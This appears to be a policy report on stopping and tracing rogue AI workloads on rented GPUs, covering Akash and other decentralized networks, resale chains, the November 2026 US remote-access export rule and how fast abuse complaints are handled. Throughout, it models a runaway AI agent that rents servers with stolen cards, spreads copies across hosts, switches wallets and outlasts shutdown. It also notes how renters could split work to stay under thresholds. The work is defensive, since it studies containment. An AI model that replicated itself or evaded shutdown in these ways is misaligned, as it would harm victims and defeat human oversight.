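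GPUs aren't always available on Akash. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Akash Network*, tried to rent one H200 but could not get any H100 or H200. They also requested several consumer GPUs, including an RTX 4090 (a gaming card), and gave up after a few hours without a bid. This was only one test, and Akash has added newer hardware since. But an attacker who loses a good GPU on Akash can't count on finding another within minutes, and this shortage may well delay a restart more than any of the network's rules do.

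The shortage doesn't matter to an attacker who already has copies on several hosts, an arrangement Akash recommends to ordinary customers who want high reliability. If the copies use the same wallet, the public record would show where the others are, but an investigator would have to persuade each host separately.

A planned product could also make restarts automatic. Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* describes contracts for GPU capacity in future months, with a pilot in early 2027. Akash's validators would check every lease hourly, and if a host stopped serving a customer, the system would look for a replacement on the open market. If a host cut off an attacker who held such a contract, the system could look for another machine for the attacker, unless Overclock Labs makes an exception for abuse.

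### Could anyone stop a job across the whole network?

Akash has no ordinary command that lets one party delete any job on any host. Several parties have nearly equivalent powers, although some of these powers have never been needed against a single job.

 The table compares these powers with known examples of their use.

| Party | What it could do | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Console operator | Close the jobs of card customers, because it signs for their wallets | Limited free-trial jobs to 24 hours, with automatic closure |
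| Overclock Labs | Write new software and urge hosts and validators to install it | Worked with validators against a spam attack in March 2025 |
| AKT holders | Vote for new rules or a software upgrade | Approved a move to another blockchain |
| Validators | Install an upgrade, refuse transactions or stop the blockchain | Helped to change transaction costs within hours during the spam attack |

The Console operator has the most direct control. It can end jobs without the host's help, as shown by the automatic closure of trial jobs that Javed describes. But it can do this only to its own customers' jobs, and a customer who loses a Console account can buy AKT and return with a private wallet.

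Overclock Labs has a lot of influence but little formal power over jobs. It owns the trademarks and internet domains, and its chief executive sits on the Steering Committee, which advises on technical changes. Two of the company's executives are among the five directors of the Decentralized Cloud Foundation, which funds community programmes. But Blockworks notes that the committee has no independent authority over the network. The software is open source, so validators and hosts can keep running an old version if they dislike a new one.

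AKT holders could in theory approve an upgrade that ends every lease held by a particular wallet address. Someone would have to write and test the code, deposit at least 1,000 AKT with the proposal, win the vote and get the validators to install the upgrade. This would probably take days at least. The proposal would be public, so an attacker using that wallet could read it and move to a new one.

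Validators could act faster by stopping the blockchain, which produces no new blocks if validators with more than a third of the voting power go offline. This would prevent new leases, but existing jobs would continue because they run on the hosts' own machines. According to Javed, hosts can now check a renter's login without contacting the blockchain, so the renter could keep controlling the job. Hosts could not close their bids while the blockchain was stopped. Stopping it could slow a model that was spreading to new hosts, but it would leave the first copy running and interrupt business for everyone.

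The response to the spam attack shows that the developers and validators can coordinate quickly. But higher transaction costs apply to everyone, so validators can agree on them without deciding whether one customer is guilty. A request to end a particular lease would be much more controversial on a network that advertises its resistance to censorship. Even if the developers and validators agreed to end the lease, the job would stop only if the host's software shut it down, and a dishonest host could keep the container running.

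These powers will change as Akash moves to Solana, a much larger blockchain. Akash (2026) announced the 24-month move in November, after 97% of the vote went in favour. Solana's validators are unlikely to halt the chain over one GPU job, because that would also stop thousands of unrelated applications. But a Solana program can have an upgrade key that lets its holder replace the code. If Akash's new program has one, a small group might be able to change the lease rules faster than Akash's validators can today.

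### Central schedulers and corporate sales

"Decentralized" can describe who owns the GPUs, who keeps the records or who decides where a job runs. A network can have thousands of independent hosts and still depend on one company to sign up customers and assign their jobs.

Aethir, which calls itself the largest decentralized GPU network, sells some of its capacity through Axe Compute, a Nasdaq-listed company. Aethir (2026) describes a multi-year contract worth $260 million for a single cluster of 2,304 Nvidia B300 GPUs. Axe Compute handles the contract, service guarantees and legal compliance, while Aethir provides the hardware. For this customer, the arrangement is close to an ordinary neocloud lease. An investigator would ask Axe Compute for the customer's name, but would probably have to go to Aethir or the host to get a server shut down.

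io.net combines GPUs from many suppliers into clusters, and its own platform checks the machines and places the customers' jobs. Render began with 3D graphics. Artists upload their scenes, and the network divides the images among GPU owners. A host that accepts only rendering work runs known graphics software rather than any program the customer likes, so an attacker would struggle to run a language model there. Render has since added AI computing, which gives customers more freedom. Nosana uses a program on Solana that keeps a queue and matches each job with the next available host.

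Bittensor is a blockchain that divides token rewards among many smaller networks, called subnets, each with its own task. One of them, Chutes, runs AI models for customers on hosts' GPUs. Chutes writes in *I Built an Open Source TEE Stack for Confidential GPU Compute* that it has published its management software and its policies for admitting workloads. With a shared admission system, Chutes can presumably refuse a program on all its hosts at once. It says anyone can inspect the code and confirm that it has no way to read users' data. But it was still working on reproducible builds, which help outsiders check that the software in use comes from the published code.

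The table below describes each network's basic design. "Presumably" marks a conclusion drawn from who runs the scheduling or the sales.

| Network | Who admits hosts | Who assigns jobs | Who holds identity | Who can delete a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | Anyone can register; renters can insist on audited hosts | The renter chooses among bids | The Console for card customers; possibly nobody for wallet users | Renter and host; the Console for its own customers |
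| io.net | The platform, after hardware checks | The platform | The platform, as far as it asks | Renter; presumably the platform; the host locally |
| Aethir through Axe Compute | Presumably Aethir | Presumably Aethir, under Axe Compute's contract | Axe Compute | Customer; presumably Aethir or the host |
| Render | The network | The network's scheduler | The network's account system, as far as it asks | Customer; presumably the scheduler; the host locally |
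| Nosana | The network, with different rules for different groups of hosts | A queue on Solana | Possibly nobody for wallet users | Renter; the host locally |
| Chutes on Bittensor | The subnet's registration and Chutes' checks | Presumably Chutes' management software | Presumably Chutes, as far as it asks | Customer; presumably Chutes; the host locally |

A central scheduler makes it much easier to stop a job permanently, because it can delete the job on one host and refuse to start it on the next. On Akash, each new host has to discover the problem independently. But someone who breaks into a central scheduler could also start jobs on many machines, and customers who chose the network to avoid depending on one company still depend on the one that runs the scheduler.

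### How large these networks are

Akash publishes fairly detailed figures, which Javed compares for 2024 and 2025.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments created | 553,848 | 3,135,110 |
| New leases | 123,342 | 126,025 |
| Active deployments at year's end | 4,294 | 1,330 |
| Total spending | $1.38 million | $3.15 million |

Most of the increase in deployments came from requests that never became jobs. A deployment without a lease runs nothing, and at most one deployment in 25 led to a lease in 2025, compared with about one in four or five the year before. Some of the requests may have come from the spam attack in March, or from programs that kept requesting GPUs when none were available. This makes it doubtful that the rise in deployments, together with the fall in active ones, is a sign of AI agents renting GPUs for short tasks, as Javed suggests.

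Spending is a better measure of how much people used the network. The $3.15 million spent would pay for about 129 H100s running all year at $2.80 an hour, the price on a one-year contract in August 2026. Akash says it has more than 1,000 GPUs and that customers use about 60% of them on average. If all the spending went on GPUs, customers paid about 60 cents per GPU-hour, which suggests that many of the GPUs are older or consumer models.

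Akash is also recruiting smaller hosts. In February 2026, it opened early access to Homenode, an operating system that lets owners of gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 rent them out from home. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for smaller models, but the compressed weights of Kimi K3 alone would fill 59 cards. Spread across 59 homes, the model would run very slowly, and it would normally stop whenever one owner turned off a PC.

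Aethir claims to be far larger than Akash, with over 430,000 "GPU containers" in 94 countries. That figure comes from Aethir's marketing, and a GPU container isn't necessarily a whole GPU, so it isn't directly comparable with Akash's count. The Axe Compute contract is a better indication of the difference, because it is worth about 82 times what all of Akash's customers spent in 2025, although it covers several years.

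## Laws that make suppliers check a reseller's customers

Most of the companies described so far decide for themselves how much information to ask customers for. A neocloud can check that a broker pays its bills and let the broker find out who rents the servers. Since 2023, researchers and the US government have proposed several ways to make suppliers ask for more, and a US rule requiring them to do so took effect on 19 November 2026.

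### From bank accounts to rented GPUs

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal is modeled on know-your-customer checks in banking. A bank has to verify who a customer is, find out roughly what the account is for and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require much the same of companies that rent out computing power, but only for customers who use enough to develop the most advanced models. The government would adjust this threshold over time. Providers would keep records on these customers and report the high-risk ones.

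The checks would warn the government of sudden advances in AI. They would also narrow a gap in export controls, since a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a chip could often rent the same chip in another country. Egan and Heim wanted other governments to adopt similar checks, because customers could otherwise move to a provider abroad.

Checks on a provider's direct customers can miss the people who rent through a broker. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule to address this in January 2024.

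The proposal applied to US companies that sell "infrastructure as a service" (rented computers on which customers run their own software). These companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer logged in. They would also have had to verify the customer's identity and keep the records for two years after the account closed.

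A US reseller counted as a provider, so if it sold a larger cloud's servers to somebody abroad, it would have had to check that customer itself. The department made US suppliers responsible for their foreign resellers, which were harder for it to reach. A supplier had to make sure that the reseller ran an identification programme of the same standard, give the department the reseller's written procedures on request, and end the relationship if the reseller didn't follow them.

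Suppose the broker that rents a server to the translation company is in Singapore and buys its capacity from a US cloud. Under the proposal, the cloud would have had a document describing how the broker checks its customers, but only the broker would have had the translation company's name. An investigator would still have had to ask the broker for that name, but the broker would have been much more likely to have a verified one.

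The identity checks had no minimum size, so they would have covered a foreigner who rented one server for an afternoon. This would have helped trace a small runaway job. But the checks would not have covered American customers, so an attacker with a stolen American identity might have avoided them.

A separate part of the proposal would have required reports when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. That part depended on the 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks are instead based on a January 2021 order. The proposal is not binding until the department issues a final rule, which it had not done by the middle of 2025 and does not appear to have done since.

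### Chips that China may buy and chips it could only rent

The rules now in force grew out of export controls, which regulate chip exports based on where a chip is going and who will get it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences. In January 2026, it relaxed its policy on some sales to China through the rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

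BIS now reviews applications to export the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and similar chips to China case by case, according to the agency's page *News and Updates*. The applicant must show, among other things, that the Chinese purchaser has export compliance procedures, including customer screening. A cloud company would therefore need a way to screen the people who rent its chips. BIS's announcement doesn't describe what the screening must cover. As in the 2024 proposal, the supplier must vouch for a foreign company's checks without necessarily seeing its customers' names.

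Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips are "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The National Law Review (2026) notes that the rule did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies that could not buy these chips therefore appeared free to rent them in third countries, as ByteDance did in Norway.

In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers that providing chips to a rental company that trains models for Chinese-headquartered firms was a red flag, because the models might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The warning didn't ban ordinary commercial rentals.

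### What needs a licence since November 2026

The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates renting by controlling the chips. It applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, and to companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Export lawyers call the embargoed countries Country Group D:5, which has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran. This section calls either kind of company a "covered company."

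Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. "Knowledge" includes being aware that this is highly probable. BIS decides applications case by case, and its usual licence exceptions do not apply.

Access through an intermediary also counts, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting from a Japanese broker. The rule also covers a customer from elsewhere who trains or helps train models for a covered company, or provides models to it, according to a BIS explanation quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If a Dutch laboratory rents 1,000 GPUs to build a model for a Chinese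 carmaker, that computing power may count as though the carmaker had rented it.

A chip's use can change long after its sale. Suppose a data centre buys 1,000 GPUs for a German customer, loses the contract and wants to rent the same GPUs to a covered company. BIS treats the change as a new transfer within the country, even though the chips haven't moved, and the data centre's owner or operator must get a licence first. A seller that ships covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement.

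BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as one system. The link can be digital, so the facilities can be far apart. An operator that spreads one Chinese customer's work over three linked sites has to count the computing power of all three.

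It is less clear how this applies to marketplaces. On Vast.ai, an ordinary rental stays on one host's machine and the hosts don't share work, so using the same website probably doesn't link their sites on its own. A platform that automatically moves jobs between data centres looks more like a single system.

### Working out 12,000,000 TPP

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832 (1,979 × 8). A data centre therefore passes the threshold of 12,000,000 with its 758th H100 (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96).

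| GPU | TPP per GPU | GPUs needed to pass the threshold | Share of the threshold for one eight-GPU server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.1% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 1.4% |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 3.6% |

The threshold is low for a training cluster. ByteDance's 2,304 B200 chips in Norway come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. According to the National Law Review, BIS told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Ninety-five H100 servers are enough to pass the new threshold, and they draw only about one megawatt at full load.

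The threshold is high for someone who rents a few machines. An eight-GPU H100 server has 126,656 TPP, about 1% of the threshold. A compressed copy of Kimi K3 running on three such servers uses about 3%. On B200 servers, a covered company could run 41 copies of that model and still be just below the threshold.

Small rentals matter more if BIS adds them together. Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight describe the threshold as covering access for "companies" in the plural, which suggests a single total for all of a data centre's covered customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to "a" company, which suggests a separate total for each customer. If BIS uses a single total, 95 unrelated Chinese start-ups with one H100 server each would together pass the limit, but none would come close to it if BIS counts each company separately.

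A large customer could still split its work among unrelated operators. If a covered company rents 700 H100s from each of ten such operators, every operator is under the threshold, but the company has 7,000 GPUs and about 111 million TPP. Holland & Knight points out that dividing capacity among linked sites doesn't avoid the rule, but these ten sites aren't linked, and a seller that supplies one may never hear of the other nine.

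### How far down the chain a chip seller must look

BIS expects a chip seller to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks and to be able to show it to the agency, so that the seller can't simply say it didn't know who would rent the chips. The checks have to establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers. The National Law Review writes that BIS included ownership to stop companies from using restructurings or spin-offs to get around the rule.

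If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller then needs a licence to go ahead, unless it first resolves the doubt.

A supplier may have to ask about the broker's customers too. Suppose the neocloud with 128 servers is outside the United States, its servers contain H100s and it wants to buy more. It leases all 128 to a larger cloud, which rents 80 to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company and 16 to the broker. The subsidiary's 80 servers have about 10.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the broker rents its 16 to another covered company, the total rises to 96 servers and almost 12.2 million TPP. On the stricter reading, the data centre has now passed the threshold because of a customer that only the broker can name.

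The chip seller asks the neocloud about its customers, the neocloud asks the larger cloud, and the larger cloud asks the broker. The broker may refuse to name its customers for fear of losing them to its supplier. It could promise in writing that no covered company uses its servers, but BIS wants information "sufficient to verify compliance", and a promise alone might not be enough. An independent auditor might satisfy both sides by checking the broker's customer list without passing on the names.

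The broker's silence about its customers would matter much less if the Malaysian subsidiary weren't a customer. The broker's 16 servers have about 2 million TPP, a sixth of the limit, so if the seller could verify that nobody else at the data centre was a covered company, the total would stay below the limit whoever the broker's customers were. The rule therefore puts a lot of pressure on chains that end in large rentals to Chinese companies, and much less on brokers with a few dozen GPUs.

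Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need information about their customers' customers, and that existing agreements may not entitle them to it. A neocloud that has leased capacity to a larger cloud for three years would need that cloud's consent to add such a clause, and the cloud might want a lower price in return.

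Chip makers can also limit sales when no law requires it, as Nvidia did when it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The November rule gives Nvidia a legal reason to ask an operator abroad for its customer checks before shipping it more chips. An operator that needs those chips would find it hard to refuse.

Sellers also have a financial reason to take the presumption seriously. In February 2026, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for unlicensed exports to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. The engineering company Bosch, which reported its own violations and cooperated, agreed to pay half the value of its shipments. Neither case involved renting, but a similar penalty could cost a chip seller far more than it earned from a sale.

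### Five countries with an extra licence

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report.

The report lists the parties to the sale, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the type and number of chips. It gives BIS a fairly precise record of which company received how many chips, which helps detect smuggling. But a marketplace host's renters may change every hour, so a monthly report about a delivery can't track them.

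### Ownership matters more than the job

A data centre can comply fully with the November rule without knowing what its customers are doing. Suppose an AI agent uses a bank card stolen from a dentist in Lyon to rent one server, then attacks the hospital with it. The customer appears to be French, no Chinese company is involved and the server has about 1% of the threshold, so nothing in the rule prompts anyone to look more closely.

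Suppose a Chinese travel company wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Norway to translate hotel reviews. The rental needs a licence even though this use is harmless. The US government worries that the same computing power could train or run models for military or intelligence purposes, so it bases the licence requirement on who controls the customer and how much computing power the customer gets.

The content of a job does matter in one exception. A data centre doesn't need a licence for computing power that a covered company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that picks the next video on a social media app. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the software may rank, filter or suggest content but must not create any.

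A host would struggle to verify this, especially on bare metal. A recommender and a language model may both keep the GPUs busy all day and answer short requests from millions of people. The host would have to rely on the customer's word or get permission to inspect the servers.

The National Law Review points out that the rule's text doesn't cover chips in a US data centre, because they have not left the country. A covered company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule, though sanctions or other controls may still apply. The 2024 proposal would have made US providers check foreign customers of any size, but it would not have applied to a foreign company that rented out American chips on its own account. With both in force, far fewer foreign renters could have stayed unidentified.

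The rule may still sometimes help with tracing. A neocloud that has identified the owners of its largest customers for a chip seller will have names and contacts on file, which the police can request. But the seller asks about these customers when it delivers hardware, which may be years before the rental that causes trouble.

### Rentals that began before the rule

Some data centres were already providing covered companies with computing power above the threshold when BIS published the rule. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions".

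Losing access to new American chips would be very serious for a growing operator. It would matter less in the short term to an operator that already has all the hardware it wants, though that operator will eventually need replacements. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift or define "significant" computing power for this purpose. BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

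Either way, the licensing process is much too slow to stop an attack in progress. A refused licence might eventually lead an operator to end a whole contract, but BIS can refuse one without knowing which job runs on which server. Emergency orders to stop a particular job are a separate matter.

### Comparable duties in other countries

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to report their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This could reveal that a data centre has many more chips than it admits to, the kind of gap Bloomberg reported at Megaspeed, but it wouldn't reveal who rents them.

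China's identity rules go further. Its Cybersecurity Law requires companies that provide services such as network access to obtain their users' real identities, and large Chinese clouds verify customers before letting them run servers. In 2017, China's industry ministry told data centre and internet access companies not to sublet their internet addresses and bandwidth to others who would run the same kind of business. Banning subletting reduces the number of companies that have to pass on a customer's identity, but it also removes the lower prices and flexible terms that brokers offer. A government that can identify every customer can also use this against dissidents as well as attackers.

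The EU's Digital Services Act requires larger online marketplaces to identify sellers rather than customers, by collecting names, addresses and registration details from traders who sell to consumers. If a GPU marketplace falls under this rule, a private customer would have a better chance of learning who the host is, but the host would still not learn who the customer is. Companies that rent GPUs for business use do not count as consumers.

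EU, British and Singaporean cybersecurity laws also impose duties on some cloud companies, mainly to protect their own systems and report serious incidents. Those duties could make a neocloud harder to break into, but they don't require it to ask a reseller for its customers' names.

### Can an export agency regulate a rental?

BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. Cloud companies relied widely on this advice, which WilmerHale quotes. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access to AI chips through cloud services. That support suggests BIS didn't already have this power.

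The best argument the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has for its new control is that the licence applies to the chips. Shipping GPUs to a data centre is clearly an export, and BIS has long been able to make an export licence depend on what the recipient will do with the goods. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing one. It seems odd to forbid a company to buy 1,000 chips but let it use the same chips over the internet.

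This argument is quite persuasive for new shipments but weaker when a foreign company has owned its chips for two years and accepts a new customer without shipping anything. Calling that a "transfer" stretches the word a good deal. The US export control law of 2018 also exempts much of BIS's work from the usual court review of government agencies, so a data centre that disagrees with BIS may have trouble getting a judge to rule.

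The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of this dispute. It had some support from both parties, but it was not law as of 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. The Congress considering it ends in early January 2027, and the bill will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed by then.

Companies also object to how BIS now reads its 2023 rule. The agency says chips were always "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company was the remote user of more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. Under this reading, some rentals that companies considered legal would have needed a licence from the start, and BIS wants the companies involved to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about these past deals "significant but contestable".

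A company that read BIS's older advice about computing services had good reason to think it was following the law. BIS can point out that the words "for an entity" have been in the rule since 2023, and that it mentioned rental companies in its 2025 warning. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from June 2026 that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau applied in every country outside the United States. But the 2025 warning was about military uses, and BIS did not state in it that ordinary rentals were illegal.

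The rule's origin may affect how firmly the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to have the rule.

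### Can data centres answer the questions?

A data centre that is willing to check may still not know how much computing power a covered company receives. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) mentions customers who share machines, work that moves between connected sites and intermediaries that obscure who benefits. If a reseller sells five slots per GPU, it isn't obvious how much TPP each customer has.

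The rule doesn't demand an exact figure. A data centre that can show it is far below the threshold has little to explain, and one near it could limit how many GPUs covered companies may rent. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines for covered companies separate from the rest. That would simplify the count but would leave some GPUs idle when demand shifts.

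WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now withdrawn, would have let a company buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the older one limited what a customer could buy in a year and the new one limits how much computing power a data centre can provide to covered companies. A higher limit would spare more operators the paperwork but would also make it easier to assemble a large training cluster from a few separate rentals.

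BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The agency could still change either, but data centres and their suppliers must comply in the meantime.

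## From first report to stopped job: the steps and the time they take

An administrator can usually stop a job within seconds by deleting its container or turning off the server, which ends the attack from that machine. Most of the delay comes earlier, while the victim looks for somebody with access to the machine, convinces them that the complaint is genuine and waits for them to get permission to act.

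### Where the complaint arrives

Suppose the hospital notices the attack at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Its logs contain an internet address, and a public register called Whois lists the organisation that holds that address, usually with an email address for complaints. The organisation is probably a data centre, an internet provider or the host. It is at the machine's end of the chain and may be able to cut something off quickly, but the company that signed up the end customer, at the other end, has the customer's name.

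The email goes to an abuse desk, the team that handles complaints about a provider's customers. GPU marketplaces promise victims little at this stage. TensorDock takes complaints by email but accepts no duty to investigate them, and Vast.ai's privacy policy sets no deadline for naming a renter. A marketplace may still answer within minutes, but the hospital can't rely on that.

The hospital can save time by sending evidence that the host can check without opening the job. The host can look for the same connection in its own outgoing traffic if it has the exact time with the time zone, the port number and a few lines from the hospital's logs. A phone number also helps, because the host can call the hospital's switchboard and ask whether the complaint is real. These checks take time, but without them anybody could take a competitor offline with a fake complaint.

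### Adding up the delays

Each company in the chain has to do roughly the same work. Somebody has to reach its staff, who then verify the complaint, decide what they are allowed to do and look up the job or the next company in the chain. If the hospital has to ask the companies one after another, the delays add up:

Total time = the sum, over all parties asked, of (reaching + verifying + deciding + looking up), plus the time for the stop itself

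If each company has an 80% chance of answering in time, the chance that all three companies in a chain do so is 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and with four companies it is 41%. For a 90% chance that all four answer in time, each would need about a 97% chance.

This calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that each company responds independently of the others. In practice, several abuse desks may be closed on the same Saturday night, or good evidence from the hospital may persuade all of them.

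Finding the user's name depends on every company in the chain because each knows only the next one. Stopping the job is easier because several companies may each be able to do it alone. If the hospital knows both the host and the marketplace, it can call them at the same time, and the attack ends when the first one acts. If each has an 80% chance of acting, independently of the other, the chance that at least one acts is 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2).

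### The same attack through four arrangements

The times in this table are assumptions for a weekend night, not measurements. They are in minutes.

| Party | Reach | Verify | Decide | Look up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cloud or neocloud with night staff | 15 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 60 |
| Data centre | 15 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Small host | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 120 |
| Marketplace, or operator of Akash's Console | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 120 |
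| Larger cloud that sublets servers | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Broker without night staff | 240 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 300 |

When a cloud company rents its own hardware directly to users, the hospital makes one call. After an hour, the company knows which customer is responsible and can delete that customer's job.

On a marketplace, the address leads to the data centre that houses a small host's server. The data centre takes an hour to find the host, who takes another two hours to identify and stop the container. The marketplace then needs two more hours to find the renter's account and check whether it has other jobs. The attack from this machine ends after three hours, but the hospital or the police wait five hours for a name.

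The resale case involves the neocloud, the larger cloud and the broker described earlier. The neocloud rents out bare metal, so after an hour it can turn off the server but not an individual job. The larger cloud needs two hours to find out that the broker has the server. The broker's staff are asleep and take another five hours to delete the job and name the translation company. If the neocloud used another firm's internet addresses, the hospital would have to contact that firm first, adding a fourth party.

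On a token-based network such as Akash, the hospital's report again goes through a data centre and a small host, and the container stops after three hours. The host can see the renter's wallet address immediately and look for that wallet's other leases in the public record. If the renter paid by card through the Console, its operator can provide a name two hours later, but there may be no name to find if the renter used a private wallet.

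| Arrangement | First possible cut to the machine | Only the attacker's job stops | Name found | Chance of a name at 80% per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cloud | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 80% |
| Marketplace | 1 hour, by the data centre | 3 hours | 5 hours | 51% |
| Two-step resale | 1 hour, by the neocloud | 8 hours | 8 hours | 51% |
| Token network | 1 hour, by the data centre | 3 hours | 5 hours, or never | 51%, or none with a private wallet |

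Different assumptions would change the order. For example, a marketplace with night staff could stop a job sooner than a direct cloud that doesn't read complaints until Monday. The longest step in the first table is reaching the broker, which takes four hours. If the broker answered the phone within 15 minutes, the resale case would take four and a quarter hours instead of eight, while a faster delete command would save only a few seconds.

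### One job or the whole machine?

In the resale case, the neocloud can turn off the server seven hours before the broker can delete the job. Whether it should do so depends mainly on who else is using the server.

If the translation company has rented the whole server, turning it off takes service away from nobody else. But if the broker has sold shared slots on it to 40 customers, and it stays off until the broker wakes up, the other 39 would lose 7 hours of service each, or 273 hours in total. Turning it off may still be right if the hospital can't treat patients, but would be hard to justify if the attacker is only guessing passwords, without success.

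The neocloud can also block traffic from the server to the hospital's addresses as soon as it has verified the complaint, with little effect on other customers. The block protects only this hospital, so a model that is attacking twenty organisations can continue with the other nineteen. The block gives the neocloud time to reach the broker but doesn't replace stopping the job.

### When stopped jobs come back

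Stopping one job may not be enough if somebody keeps starting new ones. If new jobs start at a steady rate, the number running at once is that rate multiplied by the average time a job runs before somebody stops it, a relationship known as Little's law. With six new jobs an hour and an average of five hours each, 30 jobs are running at once.

Starting from zero, the number of running jobs rises by six an hour for five hours, reaching 30. After that, people stop six jobs every hour while six new ones start, so they may be working hard without reducing the total. Halving the average time to stop a job, to two and a half hours, reduces the total to 15, as does halving the number of new jobs per hour.

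Stopping a job quickly reduces the time an attacker has on the hardware. Knowing who the customer is can also reduce the number of new jobs, because the seller can refuse the next order and perhaps warn other sellers. An attacker who can open a new account in minutes with another stolen card gets around this, so on a network with anonymous wallets, most of the improvement has to come from faster stops.

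The average can be misleading. Suppose hosts stop nine jobs out of ten after one hour, but nobody can trace the tenth, which runs for 41 hours. The average is still five hours (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41), and 30 jobs are still running at any time, about 25 of them untraced. Stopping the fast cases even sooner would achieve very little, whereas tracing the slow ones within a day would bring the total down to about 20.

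A job might also start other jobs. Suppose each copy of a runaway model starts another copy every four hours while it runs. If copies run for an average of three hours before somebody stops them, each starts an average of 0.75 new ones, and the copies should die out. If stopping them takes five hours, each starts an average of 1.25, and the number grows until the model runs out of money or available GPUs. In this example, the marketplace host's three hours would be fast enough to end the spread, but the broker's eight hours would be too slow.

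All these rates are invented. In AISI's tests in 2025, the best models still struggled to start copies. Hardware also limits growth. Thirty copies of Kimi K3, each on 24 H100s, would need 720 GPUs and cost about $2,000 an hour at $2.80 per GPU-hour. An attacker who doesn't pay their own bills would care less about the price but would still have to find the GPUs.

### Evidence from resold web hosting

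There is little public evidence on how quickly GPU companies stop abusive jobs. The closest comparison is probably bulletproof hosting, in which a company rents servers to criminals and helps them stay online despite complaints. These companies used to run their own networks, which defenders could simply block. Many later began reselling servers rented from legitimate providers, so a complaint has to pass through a chain much like the one behind a rented GPU.

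In *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2017), Alrwais, Liao and colleagues studied blocks of internet addresses that providers had passed on to their customers. They compared 25 copies of the Whois records, taken between December 2015 and August 2016, with records of which websites had used the addresses. They trained software to recognise malicious blocks. In tests on blocks they had already classified, the software found 98% of the malicious ones, and 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were harmless.

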